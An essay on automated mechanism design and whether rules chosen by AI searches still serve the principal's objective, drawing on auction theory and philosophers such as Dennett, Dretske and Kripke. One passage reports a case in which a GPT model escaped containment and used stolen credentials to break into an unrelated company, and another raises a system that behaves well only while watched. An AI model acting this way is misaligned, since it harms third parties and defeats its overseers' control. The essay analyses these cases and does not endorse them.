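# Whether a mechanism's objective stays the principal's when an AI system selects the rules

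## How an AI system comes to choose the rules of a market

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an allocation and payments. In an auction, for example, bidders report what they would pay, and the rules determine who gets the goods and at what price. Income taxes and schemes for matching pupils to schools are also mechanisms. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose such rules when participants pursue their own interests and only they know what those interests are. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the mechanism exists, such as a seller, a finance ministry or an advertising platform. For most of the field's history, economists worked out the rules by hand. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have handed more and more of that work to software. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) counts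 learning AI systems, from 2023 on, as both designers of mechanisms and participants in them.

### The second-price auction and the general problem

Suppose two people each submit one sealed bid for the same object. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of pricing it. If the highest bidder wins at a price fixed in advance, both bidders exaggerate, because a higher bid doesn't raise the price. If the winner pays the winning bid, both bid less than the object is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, neither can do better than bid exactly what it is worth to them.

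Consider a bidder who values the object at 100 dollars. If the rival bids 80, an honest bid wins and gains the bidder 20 dollars. A bid of 90 or 120 would gain the same amount, because the rival's bid sets the price. A false bid matters only when it changes who wins, and then it leaves the bidder worse off. If the rival bids 95, a bid of 90 loses the object, when an honest bid would have won it and gained 5 dollars. If the rival bids 110, a bid of 120 wins the object at a loss of 10 dollars. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when, as here, no participant gains by misreporting.

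The general problem has a compact form. Curry, Fan and colleagues, in *Automated Mechanism Design*, a survey of March 2025, write it as

$$\max_{a,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim P}\,[\,L(a,p,v)\,]$$

subject to two constraints, which must hold for every participant $i$, every list of types $v$ and every false report $b_i$:

$$a(v_i,v_{-i})\cdot v_i-p_i(v_i,v_{-i})\ \ge\ a(b_i,v_{-i})\cdot v_i-p_i(b_i,v_{-i})$$

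$$a(v_i,v_{-i})\cdot v_i-p_i(v_i,v_{-i})\ \ge\ 0$$

Participant $i$ has a type $v_i$, which is private information about how much each outcome is worth to them. The list of all types is $v$, and $v_{-i}$ is that list without $i$'s type. Types are drawn from the probability distribution $P$, which in practice is someone's estimate of who will participate and what they will want. The allocation rule $a$ takes the reported types and returns an outcome. The payment rule $p$ takes the same reports and returns what each participant pays, with $p_i$ the amount $i$ pays. The value of the outcome to $i$ is $a\cdot v_i$. The objective $L$ scores a pair of rules on one list of types, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that score over $P$. The first constraint, incentive compatibility, requires that $i$ do at least as well by reporting truthfully as by making any other report $b_i$, whatever the others report.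 The second, voluntary participation or individual rationality, requires that no one end up worse off than if they had stayed away.

The unknowns here are the rules, which depend on $L$. When one object is for sale and the objective is the bidders' total benefit, the second-price auction is a solution. When the objective is revenue, a theorem that Roger Myerson published in 1981 gives the solution. For two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is a second-price auction with a minimum price of one half. The minimum price raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, but it also leaves the object unsold one time in four, even though both bidders wanted it.

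Auction theory has far fewer results for sales of more than one object. Curry and colleagues reported in 2025 that almost nothing was known analytically about how to maximise revenue when selling several items to several bidders, even where a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. This makes it appealing to have a computer search for the rules.

### Ways of searching

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm named automated mechanism design and developed its first method, which the chapter *Automated Mechanism Design* describes. The designer lists the possible outcomes, the participants, a finite set of types for each participant with their probabilities, how much each type values each outcome, and the objective. The outcome for each combination of reports becomes a variable, the constraints become linear inequalities, and a standard linear-programming solver finds the best rules, provided the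 rules may include lotteries. Without lotteries, the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving it.

The chapter's example is a divorcing couple with one painting. Each spouse is strongly attached to it with probability 0.2 and mildly attached otherwise. Owning it is worth 100 to a strongly attached spouse and 2 to a mildly attached one, joint ownership is worth half as much, and burning it is worth −10 to each spouse. The objective is the couple's total welfare, with no payments and no lotteries. When honesty has to be best whatever the other spouse reports, the solver always gives the painting to the husband. Always giving it to the wife scores the same, and the objective does not include fairness. When honesty only has to be best on average, the painting goes to whichever spouse claims the stronger attachment. The couple share it if both report mild attachment,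 and the arbitrator burns it if both report strong attachment, which few human arbitrators would have thought of. On the chapter's figures, this raises expected welfare from 21.6 to about 32.5. The threat of burning deters exaggeration, because a mildly attached spouse who claims strong attachment can expect −0.4, against 0.8 for honesty.

Linear programming needs a finite list of types, and a grid fine enough to approximate continuous values grows exponentially with the number of items. A second family of methods therefore starts from samples, such as records of past auctions. The designer fixes a class of rules, for instance second-price auctions with an adjustable minimum price, and an algorithm picks the rule that does best on the samples. Learning theory then bounds how far the chosen rule's performance can fall short on new bidders. For the simplest settings, with $n$ bidders and well-behaved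 value distributions, Novikov puts the number of samples needed to come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the best revenue at roughly $n/\varepsilon^3$.

Neural networks greatly widen the class of rules. The network takes in the reports and outputs an allocation and payments. Gradient descent searches for a good rule by repeatedly making small adjustments to the network's internal numbers in whichever direction improves the score. Some constraints are built into the network's architecture. RegretNet, the best-known network for sales to several bidders, instead handles honesty through the score, which penalizes regret, the most that a participant could gain by misreporting. Training drives average regret close to zero, which is weaker than the inequality above. Curry and colleagues warn that a few rare types that the measurement misses may still gain a lot by lying. Newer networks satisfy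 the inequality exactly.

When no formula describes how people will respond to a set of rules, the designer can simulate their responses. In reinforcement learning with simulated participants, artificial players adapt to the rules in a fast inner loop, while a planner revises the rules in a slower outer loop. Reinforcement learning produced both the AI Economist, which set taxes in a simulated economy, and Democratic AI, which learned to share out a common fund in ways that players would vote for. Tacchetti and colleagues note that designing a good mechanism requires a good model of how people behave under it, but nobody can collect data on that behaviour until the mechanism exists. A language model can also write the rules as program code, as in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), where the search improves the programs over many rounds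 and repairs any that break a constraint.

### From the principal's goal to the rules in force

Automated mechanism design moves only part of the design work to a machine, although the chapter on *Automated Mechanism Design* lists among the method's advantages that it "shifts the burden of mechanism design from humans to a machine." A delegation chain, a sequence of parties and systems, connects what a principal wants to the rules that take effect. It has eight links: goal, objective, constraints, model of the participants, space of permitted rules, search, review and deployment. A working example is the Deep Neural Auction, which Alibaba built to sell advertising space on its shopping site Taobao. *Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail.

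The company wants shoppers to have a good experience, advertisers to get the results they want, and the platform to earn well, and the balance among these aims may change with its business strategy. The objective expresses them as a formula, $F=\lambda_1 f_1+\dots+\lambda_L f_L$, in which each $f$ is something measurable, such as revenue or the share of ads that users click, and each $\lambda$ is a weight that the platform sets. The engineers decide how to measure each $f$. At Taobao, they made a consequential choice to train the network largely on another model's predictions of clicks and purchases, corrected against real behaviour, because purchases are rare in the records.

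The constraints come from several sources. The Taobao engineers required rules under which advertisers do best by bidding honestly and are never charged more than they are willing to spend. *NGA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), written at the Chinese delivery and local-services company Meituan, adds limits from the business side, including how high on the page the first ad may appear and how close together ads may be.

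Whoever picks the model of the participants decides whether a given auction satisfies the constraint. Liu and colleagues observed that Taobao's advertisers want the best slot they can get below a price ceiling, whereas textbook bidders maximise profit on each sale. For bidders like Taobao's, the usual industrial format, the generalised second-price auction, is truthful, with a regret of zero. In a later paper partly from Alibaba, *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume textbook bidders and put the regret of the same format at 14.7%. Their figure rests on artificially generated bids, but the zero follows from the assumption about bidders alone. As Novikov explains, where rules allow several stable patterns of behaviour, the designer may also choose whether to score the rules by the pattern that suits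 the principal best or the one that suits it worst.

Next, somebody decides which rules the search may consider. The Taobao engineers kept the second-price format, in which ads are ranked by score and each winner pays the lowest bid that would have held the slot. They left open only the formula for the score, as long as the score rose with the bid. Zhu and colleagues left much more open. In their design, one network composes the sequence of ads, and another sets each payment as a fraction of the bid.

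The search selects the rules within the boundary. At Taobao it ran over five million logged auctions, and no person wrote the resulting scoring formula. Engineers then reviewed the formula by its effects in a live test on 1% of traffic, which covered about a billion auctions over two weeks in early 2021. The principal's weights did affect the outcome. With revenue held level, the learned formula raised the click-through rate by 11.58% when clicks were the metric to promote, and the conversion rate by 31.26% when conversions were.

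Review need not involve a person each time. *HMAF* (2026) describes a Meituan system that divides ad slots between advertisers with guaranteed contracts and advertisers who bid in real time. One of its networks retrains every day, and the new version goes live only if a measure of its ranking accuracy stays within 5% of the version in service. This check would catch a broken network, but not one that ranks just as accurately and has begun to favour different advertisers. Closer inspection may be coming. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments that altered interpretable features inside learned auctions and found, among 89 features tied to payments, 17 that raised the gains from misreporting and 11 that lowered them.

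Deployment, the last link, is again the company's decision, although with daily retraining the company decides once and the rules go on changing.

### How far this is in use

The two 2025 reviews suggest that few real markets use rules chosen by an AI system. Curry and colleagues knew of no important mechanism deployed using very general methods. Their practical example was Yahoo's tuning of a single parameter in its ad auctions, which was worth millions of dollars. Tacchetti and colleagues called the research "largely at a proof-of-concept stage" and said the resulting social and economic mechanisms were not ready for the real world.

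For advertising this is too cautious. The 2021 Taobao auction, which Zhu and colleagues call "fully deployed", is perhaps compatible with it, since a learned score inside a second-price format is not a very general method. Its successors are harder to reconcile with it. In August 2023 Zhu and colleagues tested their own design, which learns both the allocation and the payments, on 2% of Taobao's traffic, and it raised revenue per thousand ads shown by 3.2%. By mid-2025 a version of that design was the existing auction on the platform where Zheng and colleagues tested its replacement, which gained a further 1.9%. The system in *HMAF* ran on half of Meituan's live ad traffic in 2026. So in at least one large market, learned rules already help determine what advertisers pay.

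Learned rules do not govern all ad auctions. *EGA-V2* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes hand-designed second-price variants as still widely deployed, and tests its own all-in-one network only on past data. Newer designs also start in the laboratory. *DiffAuction* (2026), an auction for AI-generated image ads, reports revenue gains from simulations with two or three advertisers at a time. For taxes and redistribution, the 2025 verdict seems right, since the published work on learned rules consists of simulations and games with paid volunteers.

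### The question

In all these systems, a principal has an objective but does not write the rules that take effect. Is the objective of those rules still the principal's?

One answer is that the objective stays the principal's. The principal used the search as a tool and accepted its result, and the rules serve the end for which they were sought, however surprising they look. A second answer is that the objective becomes partly nobody's. The formula and the constraints settle some features of the rules, but others come from the training data or accidents of the search, so people live under tradeoffs that no one chose. A third answer is that the objective becomes partly the AI system's. This is not very plausible for a linear-programming solver, but it is more plausible for a language model that interprets an instruction and fills in the gaps according to whatever leanings it acquired in training.

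## Derived and original purposes, and whether they pass through a designed designer

The claim that the objective stays the principal's draws on a common view of tools. A thermostat is for keeping a room warm only because people made it and use it for that. If the same holds for every machine, an auction network has only the purposes people gave it, and the rules it selects serve those purposes too. Philosophers have examined this view mostly in debates about whether computers can think, where they distinguish derived from original intentionality.

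### What a state is about and what a device is for

Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather. The sentence "it is raining" is also about the weather, because English speakers use those words to express that belief. The belief itself doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it. John Searle built a theory of language on this difference. He holds that words have derived intentionality, which rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes original intentionality as the kind that does not derive from other intentionality, and adds that philosophers disagree about what has it.

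John Haugeland discussed the same contrast between people and their artifacts. Daniel Dennett, who counts Haugeland among his allies, attacks the view that only artifacts have derived intentionality. He thinks that human intentionality is derived too. He illustrates the view he is attacking with an encyclopedia. On that view, the encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things only because people designed it for readers. A computer that uses its text to answer typed questions is still a tool, and its one goal of answering correctly comes from us. A chess program's goal of beating its opponent is also derived.

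In simple instruments, what a state is about depends on what the device is for, so the two are easy to confuse. In *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing*, Fred Dretske uses the example of a thermometer, whose alcohol gives us the temperature because we gave it that job. If we bottled the alcohol for medicinal use, it would still expand in the heat, but it would no longer give a reading that could be false.

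What a mechanism's records are about is separate from what the mechanism is for. A recorded bid in an auction is about what an advertiser will pay, and it may or may not be accurate. The auction is for some purpose, such as earning revenue, and it could record every bid correctly while serving an end the seller never had. Much of the recent philosophy of language models deals with what their states are about. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that a model's history of selection can give its internal states the function of carrying information about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* replies that before fine-tuning these states represent only statistics about which words occur together, but neither view would establish what an auction is for.

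What a device is for also differs from what it does. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) calls these the purpose function and the effect function, and gives the example of a classifier that sorts images of faces and that someone uses to detect criminality. The classifier may sort the images well, but theories of crime give no reason to think that the sorting can serve that purpose. In the Taobao auction, the effect function of the learned formula is to rank ads by score. Its purpose function is whatever Alibaba uses the ranking for, and the question of whether the objective is still the principal's applies to the purpose function.

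### The derivation argument

Applied to mechanism design, the common view of tools becomes an argument:

1. An artifact's purpose comes from the intentions of its makers.
2. The rule search is an artifact.
3. Purposes pass through each step. If a person gives a thing its purpose, and that thing produces another in carrying the purpose out, then the product's purpose comes from the same person.

So the purpose of the mechanism is the principal's, provided that the principal had the search made.

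The opening premise is close to a definition. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes artifacts as objects that someone intentionally made for a purpose, though it also mentions accounts on which function comes from a history of selection and use. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) strongly defends the step from one thing to the next, arguing that every machine-learning system starts from an objective function that a person specified, whether it learns from labelled examples, rewards or raw text. The choice of data, the deployment, the user's instructions and later supervision add further layers of human intention. On Hilbert's account, this still holds when a second model supplies the reward, because someone gave that model its task. The one exception Hilbert allows is a system that replaced its own final goals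 with goals that nobody could trace back to any human input, which Hilbert holds no existing system can do.

### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's best-known example challenges the link between an artifact's purpose and its makers. An American factory builds a device for soft-drink machines that accepts US quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device enters an internal state, which Dennett calls Q, and accepts the coin. Occasionally a worthless metal slug also puts it into state Q. We call that a mistake, but nothing physical makes it one, since the device responds to any disc with the right weight, thickness, diameter and material. The device is a quarter detector, and accepting the slug is an error, only because its designers, builders, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

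Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. The quarter-balboas that American mints struck for Panama between 1966 and 1984 came from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. Nothing inside the device changes. But if the local holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then the first one it accepts is a correct detection, and a US quarter is now a slug. In Dennett's view, this is true even if a counter inside still shows the 1,435,792 coins it took in America. If the device reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance there means nothing, although someone may soon notice that it is useful and put it to work.

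Makers give an artifact its first purpose, and later users can give it another. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) defines an AI system as having the function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict the next word. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a related view, on which artifacts with the same technical function can differ in identity because they operate in social settings with different norms. Suppose one city commissions a scheme for matching pupils to schools to cut travel, and a second city takes over the software to mix pupils by income. The second city has adopted rules that it did not select, and different outcomes now count as failures.

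*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) goes further and argues that AI-generated rules can be law without any author's intention, as long as people use them as law. That may be right for rules that people come to follow without anyone having decided on them. For an auction it would imply too much, because bidders also use the auction, and their aim of getting advertising space cheaply would then count as its purpose. A weaker claim is enough for the Panama case, because the franchise holder picks the device for a reason.

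Dennett himself is more sceptical. He thinks the maker's intentions don't settle what a thing is for, since someone may set out to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. The franchise holder's choice doesn't settle it either, since the franchise holder may be a fool. Dennett thinks we should look at what a thing is good at, and that where two readings fit equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. This would be awkward for a principal. If a ministry commissioned a tax schedule to reduce inequality, and the schedule did little except raise revenue, it would be a schedule for raising revenue. Yet the ministry would call it a failure and order repairs, and both reactions make sense only given the purpose the ministry had in mind. As long as someone can complain about the rules and change them, their intentions count for more than the watch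 example suggests.

A harder problem is that nobody intended most of what goes on inside a learned auction. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that lasted. Since the structures make it last, forming them is a function of the minerals.

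The same reasoning applies to the divorcing couple and their painting. Burning the painting has a function, whether or not anyone foresaw it, because the threat of burning it serves the welfare that the arbitrator asked for. But the stricter rules always give the painting to the husband. Choosing him over his wife adds nothing to their total welfare, so by the test of the Roman concrete, that feature has no function, derived or otherwise.

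### Functions that a system learns

A rule search is an artifact, and Dretske's work raises the question of whether people must have assigned all of an artifact's functions or whether it can acquire some by learning. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) sets out the theory, which Dretske developed in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and later articles such as "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999). A system's output is an action, in Dretske's sense, only if an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment, and the system learns to produce the output in that state partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions, since its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and eating them brings a reward.

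A thermostat does not meet these conditions. It has a state that correlates with low temperature and turns on the heating, but an engineer made the connection. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, does not meet them either. It must have an internal state that correlates with the season, but no individual plant learned to respond to it.

Dennett objected that evolution or design could set up the same arrangement, so it isn't clear why learning should matter. Butlin concedes that a full defence would take more work, but suggests that learning makes a system partly independent of what its designers knew. This bears on mechanism design because principals use a rule search to find rules they don't already know.

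Dretske was not consistent about machines. He wrote to Dennett that an artifact could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it later. But in a 1993 paper he held that genuine intelligence cannot be artificial, because nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds the 1993 claim surprising, since Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* mentions networks that learn.

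By Dretske's conditions, a linear-programming solver has only the functions that people assigned to it, because it learns nothing. A neural auction seems to have functions of its own as well. As it trains, patterns of activity inside it come to correlate with features of the bids, and training preserves the connections through which those patterns improve the score. But the conditions are very easy to meet. Butlin points out that AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, meets them too, although it pursues no goal and, like a heart, has a function without being an agent.

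Butlin therefore adds a requirement. A system has goals only if it learns to produce outputs for the sake of what they lead to. Reinforcement learning can bring this about. In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves that estimate in the direction of

$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

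where $R$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ is the best action there, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose an action brings no reward at once but leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of 10. If the system had valued the original action at 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the expression comes to $0+9-5=4$, and the estimate rises. Over many repetitions, credit for a reward passes back to the steps that made it possible.

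RegretNet doesn't meet this requirement. The bidders' values in its next batch of training data don't depend on the rules it has just tried, so it has nothing to learn about later consequences. A search that tries one minimum price after another on an unchanging population of bidders doesn't meet it either, because Butlin excludes problems in which actions earn different rewards but don't change the environment. The tax planner in the AI Economist is a better candidate because its taxes change what the simulated workers do next, and it probably has a goal in Butlin's minimal sense.

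A system trained on a reward that someone else wrote still seems to acquire a function, though that function may be derived. A sheepdog, for example, acquires the disposition to drive sheep, but what it learns depends on what the shepherd chooses to reward. Likewise, certain connections in a trained auction survived because they raised a score, and the score measured revenue because the platform wanted revenue. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likens training to natural selection, on the ground that an optimisation process gives each of them a clear goal. The comparison is fair in that respect, but in training, a person decides what to select for.

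Learning does loosen the principal's control in one respect, because it preserves whatever raised the score in training, which may not be what the principal meant to reward. The dog may have learned to drive sheep only while the shepherd is watching. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* allows the role that training stabilised to differ from the task that people use the system for, and it gives priority to the task. On that view, the dog's purpose is still the shepherd's, but the dog is malfunctioning if it won't drive sheep unless the shepherd is watching.

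### The robot and the sleeper

In another of Dennett's cases, a machine spends four centuries choosing the means to someone else's end. You want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection. You could install it at a well-supplied site, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a freeway there. So you build a giant robot to carry it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, because you can't supervise it. Other people may have the same idea, so your robot must also be able to compete and form alliances with other robots. It will derive subsidiary goals from its assessment of its situation, and it may spend a century on one. Although the robot exists only to keep you alive, some of its projects may be bad for you, and another robot might persuade it to put some other mission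 ahead of your survival.

On the common view of tools, all the robot's purposes derive from yours, including its purpose in taking part in the alliance that kills you. You gave it the power to form alliances for your own protection, but your reason for giving it that power doesn't determine what the robot does with it.

Hilbert reports a real case with the same structure. An operator disabled the safety controls on a GPT model and gave it the sole task of scoring well on a security benchmark. The model escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company's systems, over four and a half days and roughly 17,600 recovered actions. Hilbert argues that the chain of intention holds here because the model was serving an end that people had given it. That seems right about where the end came from, but it would be odd to conclude that the operator had the purpose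 of breaking into that company.

Hilbert tries to close this gap with Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to pretend you don't intend the means you take to your chosen end. But Anscombe was speaking of means you take yourself. A principal who hands over the choice of means hasn't taken the ones the search selects, and may learn what they are only later, if at all. The remark applies more easily to a principal who has seen the means and carries on.

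Ruth Millikan's theory of proper functions, from *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), gives a more exact account of how purposes pass from a producer to its products. Roughly, a thing's proper function is what earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. Millikan adds derived proper functions to cover wholly new things, which this definition seems to leave without a function. For example, a chameleon's colour-changing system has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. On a surface that no chameleon has met before, the skin takes on a new pattern. The pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon, and it derives this function from the system that produced it.

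A rule search is like the colour-changing system. Its function is to produce rules that stand in the right relation to the objective, the constraints and the data, so even rules nobody has seen before have a function. This supports the claim that purpose passes from the principal to the search and from the search to the rules. But a chameleon may register a green leaf as brown, turn brown and get eaten, although its colour had the function of hiding it. Rules can likewise have the function of serving the principal and fail to do so. And if the search's function is to raise the value of a formula, the rules inherit that purpose, along with any difference between the formula and what the principal had in mind.

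Some features of the rules inherit no purpose. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes behaviour that a given end makes necessary from behaviour that arises when independent causes happen to meet. If designers reward long-term planning and then deploy the system where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources, even though no designer listed that as a goal. Acquiring them is a means to the end, so its purpose is derived from that end. But sometimes the training data, the setting, a user's input and an infrastructure limit combine to produce a result that nobody aimed at, and which therefore has no derived purpose.

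### Whether derivation starts with people

Dennett was making a point about people. If the robot has only derived purposes, he argues, then so do we, because natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes. Our interests can diverge from those of our genes, just as the robot's projects can diverge from the sleeper's needs. If this is right, it weakens the derivation argument. We don't think a finance ministry's aims belong to its officials' genes, so the fact that one thing's purposes derive from another would not, by itself, show whose purposes they are.

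In *Defending Non-Derived Content*, Adams and Aizawa (2006) reject Dennett's conclusion about people. They hold that thoughts have content that derives from nothing else, and that language, street signs and other artifacts get their content from thoughts. They attribute four claims to Dennett: that humans lack original intentionality, that humans have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. They argue that Dennett establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The second and third claims are also hard to reconcile, because having only derived intentionality seems to require a distinction between the two kinds.

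Adams and Aizawa cite Dennett's admission that it is embarrassing to derive human meaning from genes, which have intentionality only in a manner of speaking. They add that if people have innate knowledge, genes don't use it. It also wouldn't help Dennett if language came first and thoughts got their content from it, because language would then have content that was not derived.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, argues against the comparison between natural selection and a programmer. On this view, a purpose is derived only if its external source is enough to explain the function, rather than just helping to explain it. Nanay's shirt was white partly because he had not dripped coffee on it that morning, but its colour did not derive from that. The fact that someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles is enough to explain why that is its function,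 although opening a bottle takes more than the design.

Nanay argues that natural selection doesn't explain the functions of our minds in this way. Selection acted on our ancestors' traits, so it can explain a living person's traits only if both are the same type of thing. If we classify hearts by function, the explanation is circular. If we classify them by form, malformed hearts no longer count, and fish hearts look very different from ours. If we classify traits by ancestry, an eagle's wing belongs with the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. We could count only recent ancestors, but how recent depends on when the function changed, which makes the explanation circular again.

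This difficulty doesn't affect a trained auction, because the network that training adjusted is the one that goes into service. Nanay's standard for derivation does affect it, and the result favors the principal less than the corkscrew example suggests. Alibaba's decision to build the Taobao auction is enough to explain what the auction as a whole is for, but not why the learned formula balances one advertiser against another at the rate it does. If that rate has a purpose at all, the logged auctions and the course of the search helped to determine it. Nanay noted in 2006 that some AI systems had acquired impressive capacities without built-in routines, and that this made it more promising to deny that a computer's intentionality is derived.

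Dennett's critics have the stronger argument about people, or at least Dennett has not shown that principals lack purposes of their own. Machines get most of their purposes from people, and Hilbert is right that adding another machine to the chain doesn't change this. But the origin of a purpose doesn't settle whether it is what the person wants. The robot that has joined a rival's mission derives its purposes from the sleeper, who would be horrified by them. Conversely, a coin detector that reached Panama by mistake already does what the franchise holder would want, before anyone there has given it a purpose. A principal who asks whether an auction's objective is still its own usually wants to know whether that objective matches what the principal wants.

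## Whether an objective function states the principal's goal

Before a computer can search for rules, someone has to express what the principal wants in a form the computer can calculate. The principal's goal is what it wants the mechanism to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The objective is the formula that the search maximises. The goal and the objective can differ even when the principal itself writes the formula and gets the mathematics right.

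### A ranking without reasons

An objective function ranks outcomes by giving each one a number. It doesn't include the reason for the ranking, so people with different goals can use the same function. Suppose three finance ministries each decide to maximise a sum of everyone's welfare in which poorer people count for more. Officials in the first believe that money does more good in poor people's hands, those in the second think that past governments cheated the poor and owe them compensation, and those in the third fear riots. A search would return the same tax rules to all three. They would disagree only later, for instance if the threat of riots passed and the third ministry lost its reason for the extra weight.

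A single goal can also be written as several formulas. Some theories of justice set a condition that a distribution either meets or fails, such as everyone having enough. Under others, the best distribution maximises a quantity, such as the income of the worst-off person. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) calls these criterion-type and optimisation-type theories. A search needs a quantity to optimise, so a ministry that wants everyone to have enough must decide how to measure progress towards that. Suppose enough means 10 coins, one person has 9, another has 2, and the planner has one coin to give away. The planner could minimise the number of people below 10, the total shortfall, or the sum of the squared shortfalls, all of which equal zero only when everyone has enough. Under the first objective, the coin goes to the person with 9. Under the second, it can go to either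 person, and under the third, it goes to the person with 2.

Even when two formulas rank every outcome identically, a search can select different rules under each, because it usually maximises an average. Suppose one set of rules always scores 100, and another scores 50 or 160 with equal chance. The second has the higher average, 105. If the designer replaces every score with its logarithm, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the first set now has the higher average, 4.61 against 4.49. A principal may be sure which outcomes are better and have no opinion about risk, but any formula it picks will imply an attitude to risk.

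Mathematics can't determine which of these formulas to use. *From Gravity to Confinement* (2026) models the redistribution of wealth with equations from physics, but someone else has to supply the target distribution. A utilitarian planner would supply a different target from one who follows John Rawls in putting the worst-off person first. Given a target, the model calculates how progressive the taxes should be and how long the change would take. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) likewise treats total benefit, equality and protection against the worst case as answers to different questions. It adds that maximizing total benefit may severely harm a small group. Giving that group a larger weight makes the harm visible but doesn't settle whether the group has a right not to suffer it. A designer could write the right into the constraints instead, but would then have to decide in advance who has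 it and what it covers.

### What makes a formula mean one goal and not another

Suppose a ministry has chosen a formula and agrees with its ranking in every case that officials have considered. Other goals would produce the same rankings in those cases, so something besides this agreement must determine which goal the ministry meant. Saul Kripke raised this kind of difficulty about arithmetic in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein.

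Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the right answer is 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations. Remembering an instruction such as "count the two heaps together" doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't help either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and the sceptic is asking what the person ought to answer.

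Writing the objective as a formula in a computer program does not avoid the problem. The program returns a value for any input, but this only determines what the computer will calculate, not whether that is what the ministry meant. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) considers the related suggestion that an objective function resembles a disposition because it covers new cases as well as old ones.

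The sceptic's question also arises in more ordinary cases. One ministry may want to balance equality against output, while another wants the same balance only if low earners never face higher tax rates than high earners. As long as the best-scoring taxes happen to meet this condition, both ministries will approve the same formula and results. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, and that this causes trouble when a machine is good at finding new ways to achieve its goal. A rule search is useful because it finds rules that nobody has considered, but past agreement is the weakest guide to whether both ministries would approve of those rules.

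The usual reply is that a formula doesn't have to fix its own meaning. According to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), Wittgenstein held that if following a rule were only a matter of interpretation, any action could be made to fit the rule. A rule has force only within a practice in which people learn rules, apply them and correct one another. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as saying that a community's shared standards determine what counts as following a rule correctly. On this view, a ministry's other intentions, its past budgets and the complaints it takes seriously help settle what its formula is for.

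This rules out most of the sceptic's alternatives. No ministry wants equality and output up to some limit and the number 5 beyond it, and officials would call such a clause in a program a bug. If they have rejected such taxes before, their record may even settle the proviso about low earners.

The search uses only the formula it is given. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* contrasts a speaker, whom other people keep correcting, with a language model under test, which faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of judgements about a fixed set of cases. An objective is also fixed while a search is running. Officials can correct the result afterwards, but only if somebody examines it and sees what is wrong.

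The practice may also fail to settle the question. Members of a parliament can vote for the same formula for different reasons, then disagree about a case that none of them foresaw. They can decide how to handle the case, but it is less clear that their decision would reflect what they had meant all along. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives to contracts that leave gaps, and treats this sort of misspecification as fundamental, not just a product of poor engineering.

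### Equality multiplied by productivity

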